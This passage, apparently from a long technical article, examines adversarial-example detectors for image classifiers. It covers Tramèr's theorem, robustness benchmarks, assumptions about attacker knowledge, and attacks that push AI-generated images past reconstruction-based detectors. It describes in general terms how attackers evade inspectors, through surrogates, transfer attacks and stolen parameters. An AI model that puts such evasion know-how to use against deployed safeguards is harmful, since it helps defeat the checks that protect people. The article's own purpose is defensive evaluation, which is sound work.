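Conversely, given a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2, Tramèr builds a detector whose robust risk with detection at ε is at most β. The detector rejects x′ if any input within ε/2 of it gets a different label, and otherwise keeps the classifier's label.

To see why this works, suppose the classifier is robust on x, and the detector accepts some x′ within ε of x. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. It has the right label because it is close to x, and the same label as x′ because the detector found no disagreement around x′. So x′ has the right label too. (The theorem claims to cover every metric, but this step needs a halfway point, which the L2 and L∞ norms provide and some metrics do not.)

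The detector loses accuracy on normal inputs because it also rejects any normal image that is too close to a different label. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard as 93.6% accurate on normal images and 75.28% accurate under attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. A detector for 16/255 built from this classifier would reject the 18.3% of normal images that the classifier labels correctly but mislabels under attack. At that rate, the detector at the server-room door would wrongly reject more than 1,800 photographs a month.

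The search for a different label is again too slow to do exactly. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead uses PGD to look for one within a small radius, which was 2/255 in its CIFAR-10 tests. Against attacks with a budget of 8/255, rejecting inputs on this basis raised an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 44.8% to 63.4% in one table, but only to 45.8% in another that appears to describe the same kind of defence and attack.

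### What 14 detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most papers do not report the robust risk with detection, so he estimated an upper limit for it by adding three rates:

risk ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + classifier's error rate on normal inputs,

where the false-negative rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%. Its risk is at most 44%, so its claimed robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. The sum may count the same image twice, so the real claim could be stronger. An AUC alone gives no useful limit, and Tramèr left out papers that report nothing else.

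For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the best one known. Miller and colleagues, for example, claimed that their 2019 detector for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45. The best classifier at the time reached 30%.

Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art. That is too strong for three of them, which exceeded the best classifier by two, four and seven percentage points. The other nine exceeded it by at least 11 points.

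The claim that a detector for MNIST withstood adaptive attacks up to an L2 distance of 8.9 cannot be true, because that distance is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label. An attacker with that budget could replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no inspector should flag.

Either these papers had accidentally achieved a breakthrough in robust classification, or their detectors were weaker than they seemed. Tramèr thinks the second is more likely, mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke several of the detectors. A paper's detection rates can be correct for the few attacks it tested, but they imply a breakthrough only if they are read as rates against every possible attack.

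### Robust-accuracy records in 2026

Tramèr's comparison used classifiers from 2021 and earlier, and the records have improved since. Bunzel lists the most robust model in each of four RobustBench categories, with robustness measured by AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 labels.

| Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
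| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so a better one may exist elsewhere.

These budgets do not match those in Tramèr's survey, but the highest accuracy recorded at a small budget is also an upper bound on the best known accuracy at larger ones. For example, a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255 would have at least 81% at 8/255, and no listed model does. These bounds are enough to recheck five of the 12 detectors.

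| Images | Implied classifier | Best in Tramèr's survey | Limit from the 2026 leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% at L2 0.85 | 66% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% at L∞ 2/255 | 85% | 95.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81% at L∞ 10/255 | 59% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% at L∞ 13/255 | 44% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 76% at L∞ 5/255 | 30% | 62.12% |

The limit in the second row is the highest accuracy on normal images among the listed robust CIFAR-10 models, since accuracy under attack cannot exceed it. All five claims still exceed the best known classifiers, even though the leaderboard allows extra training data and Tramèr's CIFAR-10 comparison did not.

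The leaderboard has no results for an L2 distance of 1.45, so it cannot settle the case of Miller and colleagues. A classifier with 75% accuracy at that distance would also have at least 75% at an L∞ budget of 6.6/255, because no change within that budget has an L2 norm above 1.45. Today's best model reaches at least 75% at that L∞ budget, but it may do worse against an L2 attacker, who can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. The claim looks less extraordinary than it did when the best classifier reached 30%, but there is no evidence that any classifier has matched it.

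A detector can also pass this check without being robust. Ko and Lim's inspector was 98.39% accurate against PGD on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Even if all its errors were false positives, its false-positive and false-negative rates would add up to about 10.5%, and the classifier's own errors add less than 2%. The implied classifier's robust accuracy is therefore roughly 87.5% or more at ε = 0.05. A classifier in Tramèr's survey reached 94% at ε = 0.25, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt Ko and Lim's figures. However, those figures were measured only against static attackers.

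Palumbo and colleagues' full method, which also retrains the network on the images it is about to label, reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They count it as positive evidence that this is below a "theoretical upper bound" of 79%. But 79% was only the best result at 4/255 when Tramèr wrote, so later work can beat it.

### Certified detectors

A certified defence comes with a proof, for each image it covers, that no perturbation within the budget can succeed, so a better attack cannot lower its robust accuracy. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues.

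| Detector's L∞ budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Classifier's L∞ budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

In both rows, the detector does about as well as a classifier with half the budget, which is consistent with the theorem. At the same budget of 8/255, the option to reject inputs raises certified accuracy only from 33% to 37%.

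The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because there are only two pairs. Tramèr also points out that slow computation clearly can help with certification, since anyone with unlimited time could check every image within the perturbation budget. A certified detector that did much better than these would therefore be less suspicious than an uncertified one that did.

### Attacks without a metric

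The proof adds two distances, so the distance must obey the triangle inequality. Patch attacks change a small connected area of the image as much as the attacker likes, and their size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover. This measure violates the triangle inequality. If one patch covers 25 pixels in the top-left corner of a CIFAR-10 image and another covers 25 in the bottom-right corner, a single square patch that makes both changes has to cover all 1,024 pixels, while the triangle inequality allows at most 50.

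The argument does work if the patch has a fixed position, such as a pair of eyeglass frames that always covers the same pixels. Two changes to those pixels are then equivalent to one. If a detector is robust to every pattern on the frames, a slow classifier can try every pattern until the detector accepts one, and it will be robust to the same attack, with no halving of the budget. (Tramèr does not discuss this case, but it follows from the same steps.)

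### Whether slowness makes a classifier easier to build

Tramèr is suspicious of the 12 detectors because he assumes, but cannot prove, that allowing a classifier to be slow doesn't make high robustness easier to achieve. If it made high robustness much easier, a detector's results could imply that an excellent slow classifier exists and still be correct.

His evidence is that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but the networks do much worse on new images. For one artificial task, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that greater robustness requires more data, however much computation is available. The slow classifier also gets unlimited computation only when it labels an image, so it cannot use it to find better parameters.

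Computation does matter on some artificial tasks. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which a very robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn it. Tramèr replies that people easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so some efficient process must exist for natural images. This shows that robustness does not require slow computation, but slow computation might still help.

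More recent work makes the premise less certain outside image classification. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that extra computation after the input arrives can make a defence strictly stronger. The proof concerns an artificial generative task, where one input can have many valid answers, and relies on several cryptographic assumptions. The paper also cites experiments in which language models resisted many kinds of attack better when they reasoned for longer. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a result that detection is strictly harder than correcting the output for some generative tasks.

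Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation of image defences that do extra computation on each input. None of them improved on fixed defences under adaptive attack. This result supports Tramèr's premise for the detectors he surveyed, but none of the evaluated defences used anything like the unlimited search in his construction.

### Inputs that exist but nobody can find

Robust risk with detection counts every input within the budget, whether or not an attacker could find it. Suppose an inspector for MNIST wrongly accepts only one altered version of each digit image, and which one depends on a secret the attacker cannot learn. Its robust risk is 100%, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 who can only guess would have to pick the right image out of about 10¹¹⁰⁹.

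Gluch and colleagues say that Tramèr's result holds "if computation is disregarded" and does not apply to their setting, where both sides have limited resources. They cite a 2020 construction by Garg and colleagues that uses digital signatures to make a classifier robust against any attacker with realistic computing time, on a task where no classifier is robust against an attacker with unlimited computing time.

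Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) apply the same idea to image classifiers in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*. Their system trains many two-way classifiers, each on a secret random split of the labels into two groups. A label's code records which group it falls into in each split. The system compares the classifiers' answers for an image with every label's code, and gives no answer if none is close enough. An attacker has to change many answers at once to match another label's code, without knowing the codes.

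Shi and colleagues prove that this defense is secure if the attacker must choose all queries in advance. The proof assumes that no perturbation reliably fools a randomly split classifier when the number of labels is large. They tested this assumption with PGD and MIM on CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels, so it remains untested for large numbers of labels. The proof also does not cover attackers who send thousands of queries and choose each one after seeing the previous answer.

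Tramèr's theorem does not rule out inspectors that rely on secrets against attackers with limited knowledge, queries or computing time, though this is a reasonable inference from the theorem and Tramèr does not draw it himself. The same applies to stateful inspectors, whose decisions are not a fixed function f of one input.

The theorem provides no evidence that such inspectors work. A designer who relies on a secret needs separate evidence that the attacker cannot learn it, imitate it (as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's autoencoders) or succeed without it.

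## Which assumptions a designer should make

Before choosing a detector, a designer has to decide what to assume the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except, at most, a small secret such as a key. Others consider this unrealistic for an inspector, which outsiders can rarely see. The choice matters because an attacker with full knowledge can get almost every attack past some detectors that stop nearly all static attacks.

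### The case for assuming full knowledge

Information about an inspector tends to leak, and attackers can often succeed without it. The clerk could buy the detector from its vendor, read about its design in a paper, or copy its parameters from a shared drive. If he can't get the parameters, he can train a substitute, which is how Carlini and Wagner beat MagNet. Carlini and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even from an attacker with black-box access. Their view is more convincing for designs than for parameters, since engineers, vendors and auditors all need to know the design.

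A company may also fail to notice that a secret has leaked, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A clerk who has a copy can test photographs on it at home and submit only one that he expects to pass. If he is right, the inspector raises no alarm, and the company could go on quoting a 99% detection rate that no longer applies to him.

An inspector that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less, because extra knowledge never takes away an option. The reverse is not true. But misleading gradients can make an inspector look stronger in a full-knowledge test than it is, so the test should also include query and transfer attacks.

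Worst-case testing can be worthwhile even if nobody plans to attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search might find one quickly. They accept that a defence's purpose should shape its evaluation, so a spam filter whose attackers cannot reach the model needs different tests from a self-driving car's vision system.

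### Kerckhoffs's principle and replaceable secrets

The full-knowledge assumption comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security engineers call relying on a secret design "security through obscurity".

The principle allows a secret key, and a designer might treat a detector's parameters as that key. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for such a secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by sending queries. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to the classifier's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the one he receives.

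Trained parameters do badly on the first condition because they are harder to replace than a cryptographic key. A computer can generate a new 128-bit key almost instantly, and knowing the old key doesn't help an attacker guess the new one. Retraining a detector takes longer, and attacks on the old detector may still fool the new one, as they usually did when Carlini and Wagner tried them across separately trained copies. A company that retrained its detector the day after a leak might still miss most of the clerk's photographs.

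The number of possible secrets matters too. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, whereas MagNet's random choice among eight autoencoders provides only three bits of randomness, even before an attacker exploits what the autoencoders have in common.

Blacklight's salt is closer to a real key, because the inspector can easily replace it and a nearly correct guess is useless. But the adaptive attack OARS usually beat Blacklight without learning the salt, so an inspector can fail even when it has a good secret.

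### Objections to the full-knowledge standard

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in their review of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, reject full attacker knowledge as the standard test for inspectors. Carlini and Wagner demand that designers show that an attacker who knows about the defence cannot evade it. Miller and colleagues object that this requirement leaves out false positives and may be impossible to meet, because the attacker knows even the inspector's threshold while the defender knows nothing about the attacker.

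Their main objection is that only a well-placed insider could know everything about a defence that a company keeps confidential. They think it unreasonable to expect a detector to stop insiders by itself, since companies can also restrict access to files and monitor staff. Wang and colleagues likewise call access to the detector relatively rare, and give a compromised server and a rogue employee as examples of how an attacker might get it.

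The clerk is a rogue employee, and a company that locks its server room against its own staff should expect attackers like him. But the objection still has some force, because if the clerk can copy the detector's parameters from a shared drive, restricting access to the drive is easier than building a detector that withstands his attacks.

Miller and colleagues propose a different standard, in which the attacker knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. They argue that an attacker can learn a good surrogate of the classifier by querying it, but usually can't query the detector. They also say nobody has shown that attacks on a substitute detector transfer well to the real one, but Carlini and Wagner had shown this two years earlier, though only for attackers who knew the type of detector.

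Whether an attacker can query the detector depends on what the system does after a detection. Miller and colleagues advise against displaying a "don't know" answer, because it would reveal to the attacker that the detector had flagged his input. But suppose the clerk has a copy of the classifier, as their standard assumes, and has checked that it labels his altered photograph with the manager's name. If the door stays shut, he can infer that something other than the classifier rejected the photograph, whatever the app displays. To hide this, the company would have to open the door and send a silent alert, so the lock would no longer keep him out.

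They also argue that a detector can be useful even if some attacks get past it. A larger perturbation is more likely to fool the classifier but also easier to detect, so the attacker does best with a medium-sized one. Suppose small perturbations fool the classifier 20% of the time and the detector catches 10% of those, so 18% of attempts succeed. Medium perturbations fool it 90% of the time and the detector catches 70% of those, so 27% succeed. Large ones always fool it, but the detector catches 95%, so only 5% succeed.

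In tests on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, the attacker's success rate peaked at about 13% when he did not know the detector and about 25% when he did. Building an adversarial image without trying to evade the detector took 0.72 seconds on average, over 600 times as long as checking an image.

These figures probably understate the danger. Less than a second of computing won't stop someone who needs a single photograph. The peak was also measured with the same attack strength for every image, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can try several strengths on each photograph and send one that passes. The claim of 75% robust accuracy appears to be based on the 25%, and by Tramèr's theorem that claim implied a far better classifier than any known at the time.

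### What real attackers do

Another objection is that real attackers use simpler methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then examined a deep-learning phishing detector in operational use. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and the pages in a small sample of the rest used evasion techniques known for decades.

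This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. A successful attack that nobody noticed would not appear in the database. The phishing sample also contains only pages near the detector's decision boundary, while a careful attacker pushes the input well past it, as Biggio and colleagues advised in 2013. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their answer that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

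A designer who measures the effort behind an attack only in queries would miss the time that people spend on it. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

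Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences against attackers with limited knowledge have value because such attackers are more common. They also describe Facebook's multi-layered spam detection. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries, and the system does not respond instantly. An attacker has to pass every layer and gets little feedback about which one stopped him. A delayed response would suit a spam filter better than a classifier that controls a door, where someone is waiting to enter.

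Later papers repeat the point without adding much evidence. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the failure to find a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, but gives reasons specific to network intrusion detection: outsiders cannot see the model's gradients, the systems are not built to take queries from outsiders, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. An attacker may be unable to change the number of packets without also changing the connection's size or duration, whereas changing one pixel in an image does not affect the next.

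*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might make random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. It treats this as much the same strategy as its own gradient attack, with random choices in place of the gradient. If so, a gradient attack can serve as a demanding stand-in for attackers who never compute gradients.

The methods attackers use now also depend on current defences. Attackers don't need gradient-based methods while decades-old tricks work, but an inspector that stops those tricks gives them a reason to try something harder. A designer should therefore stop the simple attacks first, but their popularity doesn't mean the inspector will never face anything else.

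### What practitioners let outsiders do

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2023, that asked 271 people who work with AI what access third parties had to their systems. The largest group, 32.8%, let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, and 25.1% gave no access. Only 7.7% said their model was publicly available.

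In 4.1% of the cases surveyed, an outsider could both access the model and submit inputs, the two conditions for a white-box evasion attack. The figure rises to 34.6% if the attack doesn't require model access. The survey therefore supports the view that research papers often assume too much access, though it also found that all six types of attack it considered, including evasion and data poisoning, were possible in some real systems.

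Query limits were usually either strict or absent. No queries were possible in 36.5% of cases, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% or so set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range most query attacks in the paper's comparison needed. In total, about 24% of cases would allow an attack that takes 1,000 queries.

The 4.1% figure is a poor guide to how often a designer can ignore white-box attackers. It covers only third parties, so it leaves out employees like the clerk. It also leaves out surrogates, although 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned models from third parties, and an attacker who can identify the original model may be able to start from the same one. The figures describe access to classifiers and data, so they don't show how often attackers know about an inspector.

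### Three deployments of an inspector

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several kinds of access an attacker may have, including access to the model itself, its scores, its decisions alone, and data resembling its training data. It lists separately what an attacker knows, such as which public model a system uses. A designer who applies these distinctions to both the inspector and the classifier will make different assumptions for different deployments.

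If a company keeps both the classifier and the inspector behind a service, most attackers can only query them and train surrogates. The designer should still assume that attackers know how both models are designed and can open many accounts. A stateful inspector makes sense, together with a detector that judges each input alone, because an attacker who works on a surrogate may send only one suspicious image. The company should also test against an attacker with full knowledge, even if it thinks such an attacker is unlikely. If the detector catches 95% of attacks built on surrogates but only 5% of attacks built on the real parameters, the company knows that theft of the parameters could remove most of its protection.

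Miller and colleagues consider a public classifier with a private inspector. The attacker can compute the classifier's exact gradients and search for an adversarial image offline, so a stateful inspector may receive nothing from him until he submits the finished image. The designer should assume that the attacker knows the inspector's design and has trained a copy of it. This assumption matters most for inspectors that get their evidence from the classifier's gradients or hidden layers, since the attacker already has the network that produces that evidence.

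When both models run on a user's device, the attacker can usually gain full knowledge of them. He can buy the same phone, extract the parameters and test as many images as he likes without the company seeing a query. If he also controls the device that makes the decision, he may not need an adversarial image. For example, if the company moved both models into the staff app, and the app sent the door the name of the person it recognised, the clerk could modify the app to send the manager's name. An inspector on a device is useful mainly against someone who does not control the device, such as a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone. The phone can still limit the thief's attempts and make random choices that he cannot predict.

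### Detectors built from public autoencoders

In a fourth deployment, the system under attack is itself a detector, which labels images as real or AI-generated. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied three such systems, called AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD. All three rely on the fact that many image generators contain an autoencoder, which usually rebuilds the generator's own images more accurately than real photographs. In the simplest version, the score is

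Δ(x) = d(x, AE(x)),

where AE(x) is the rebuilt image and d measures how different two images look. A low score means that the image is probably AI-generated. To pass a generated image off as real, the attacker has to raise the reconstruction error. (An attacker facing Ko and Lim's inspector has to keep it low.)

Demchenko and colleagues argue that this design gives the attacker white-box access. The attacker knows which generator made the image and, if the generator is public, has its autoencoder. The defender would ideally use the same autoencoder, because it should give the lowest error. Other autoencoders may fail to recognise the image even without a perturbation, and if one does recognise it, an attack built on the attacker's autoencoder may transfer to it.

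One test used PGD with 20 steps to raise the reconstruction error of 300 generated and 100 real images. The attack used no information about which of three detectors would check the image. With an L∞ budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUC of all three generally fell to 0.5 or below. Attacks on one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used other autoencoders. The attacked images were similar to the originals on one measure, but the stronger of the two attack versions made more noticeable changes.

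The argument is weaker for proprietary generators, whose autoencoders the attacker may not have, but the defender may not have them either. For images from Midjourney, a proprietary service, the detectors used autoencoders from public models, which an attacker can also download. The defender's main remaining secret is which public autoencoders it uses, and the transfer results suggest that keeping this secret gives little protection.

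A second score may make RDD harder to evade. The full version also measures how well the generator's denoising network, which turns noise into an image, can reconstruct the image's compressed form. This score became better at recognising generated images as the perturbation grew, which weakened the attack. However, the attack did not target this score, and an attacker who knew about it could try to control both scores. Replacing public autoencoders with a private trained classifier would not necessarily help either. Demchenko and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used a surrogate to cut such a classifier's AUC from 0.95 to 0.22.

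### From an assumption to a claim

Assuming that attackers know the design is a sensible default for all four deployments. A designer should protect the parameters, but should also know how much security would remain if they leaked. The table shows what follows from each assumption about the attacker.

| The attacker | Design this favours | Evaluation required | Claim permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
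| Knows the classifier and ignores the inspector | A cheap detector with few false alarms | Several strong attacks on the classifier, at several budgets | A detection rate for those attacks |
| Knows the classifier and the inspector's design | A detector whose copies share few weaknesses, or one with an easily replaced secret | Attacks built on copies that the tester trains | A detection rate for those attacks while the parameters stay secret |
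| Knows both models completely | Fresh random choices, training against adaptive attackers, or a certified defence | Attacks on both models at once, plus query and transfer attacks | An upper limit on worst-case detection, or a guarantee if there is a proof |
| Can only send queries | A stateful inspector with limits on queries | Adaptive attacks across many accounts, plus surrogate attacks | The queries or accounts that the tested attacks needed |
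| Has the public parts of the detector | Additional evidence from other sources | Attacks through each public part, tested on the whole detector | A detection rate for those attacks |

Ko and Lim's evidence belongs in the first row. Their attacker knows the classifier's parameters but ignores the inspector. On MNIST digits, with attacks at ε = 0.1, the inspector separated successful attacks from normal digits with an average AUC of 0.9583 for FGSM, 0.9942 for PGD and 0.9944 for MIM.

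To move to the second row, a tester would have to train new autoencoders on the classifier's saliency maps, build digits that fool both the classifier and the new autoencoders, and send those digits to the original inspector. A company would also need the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate it could tolerate.
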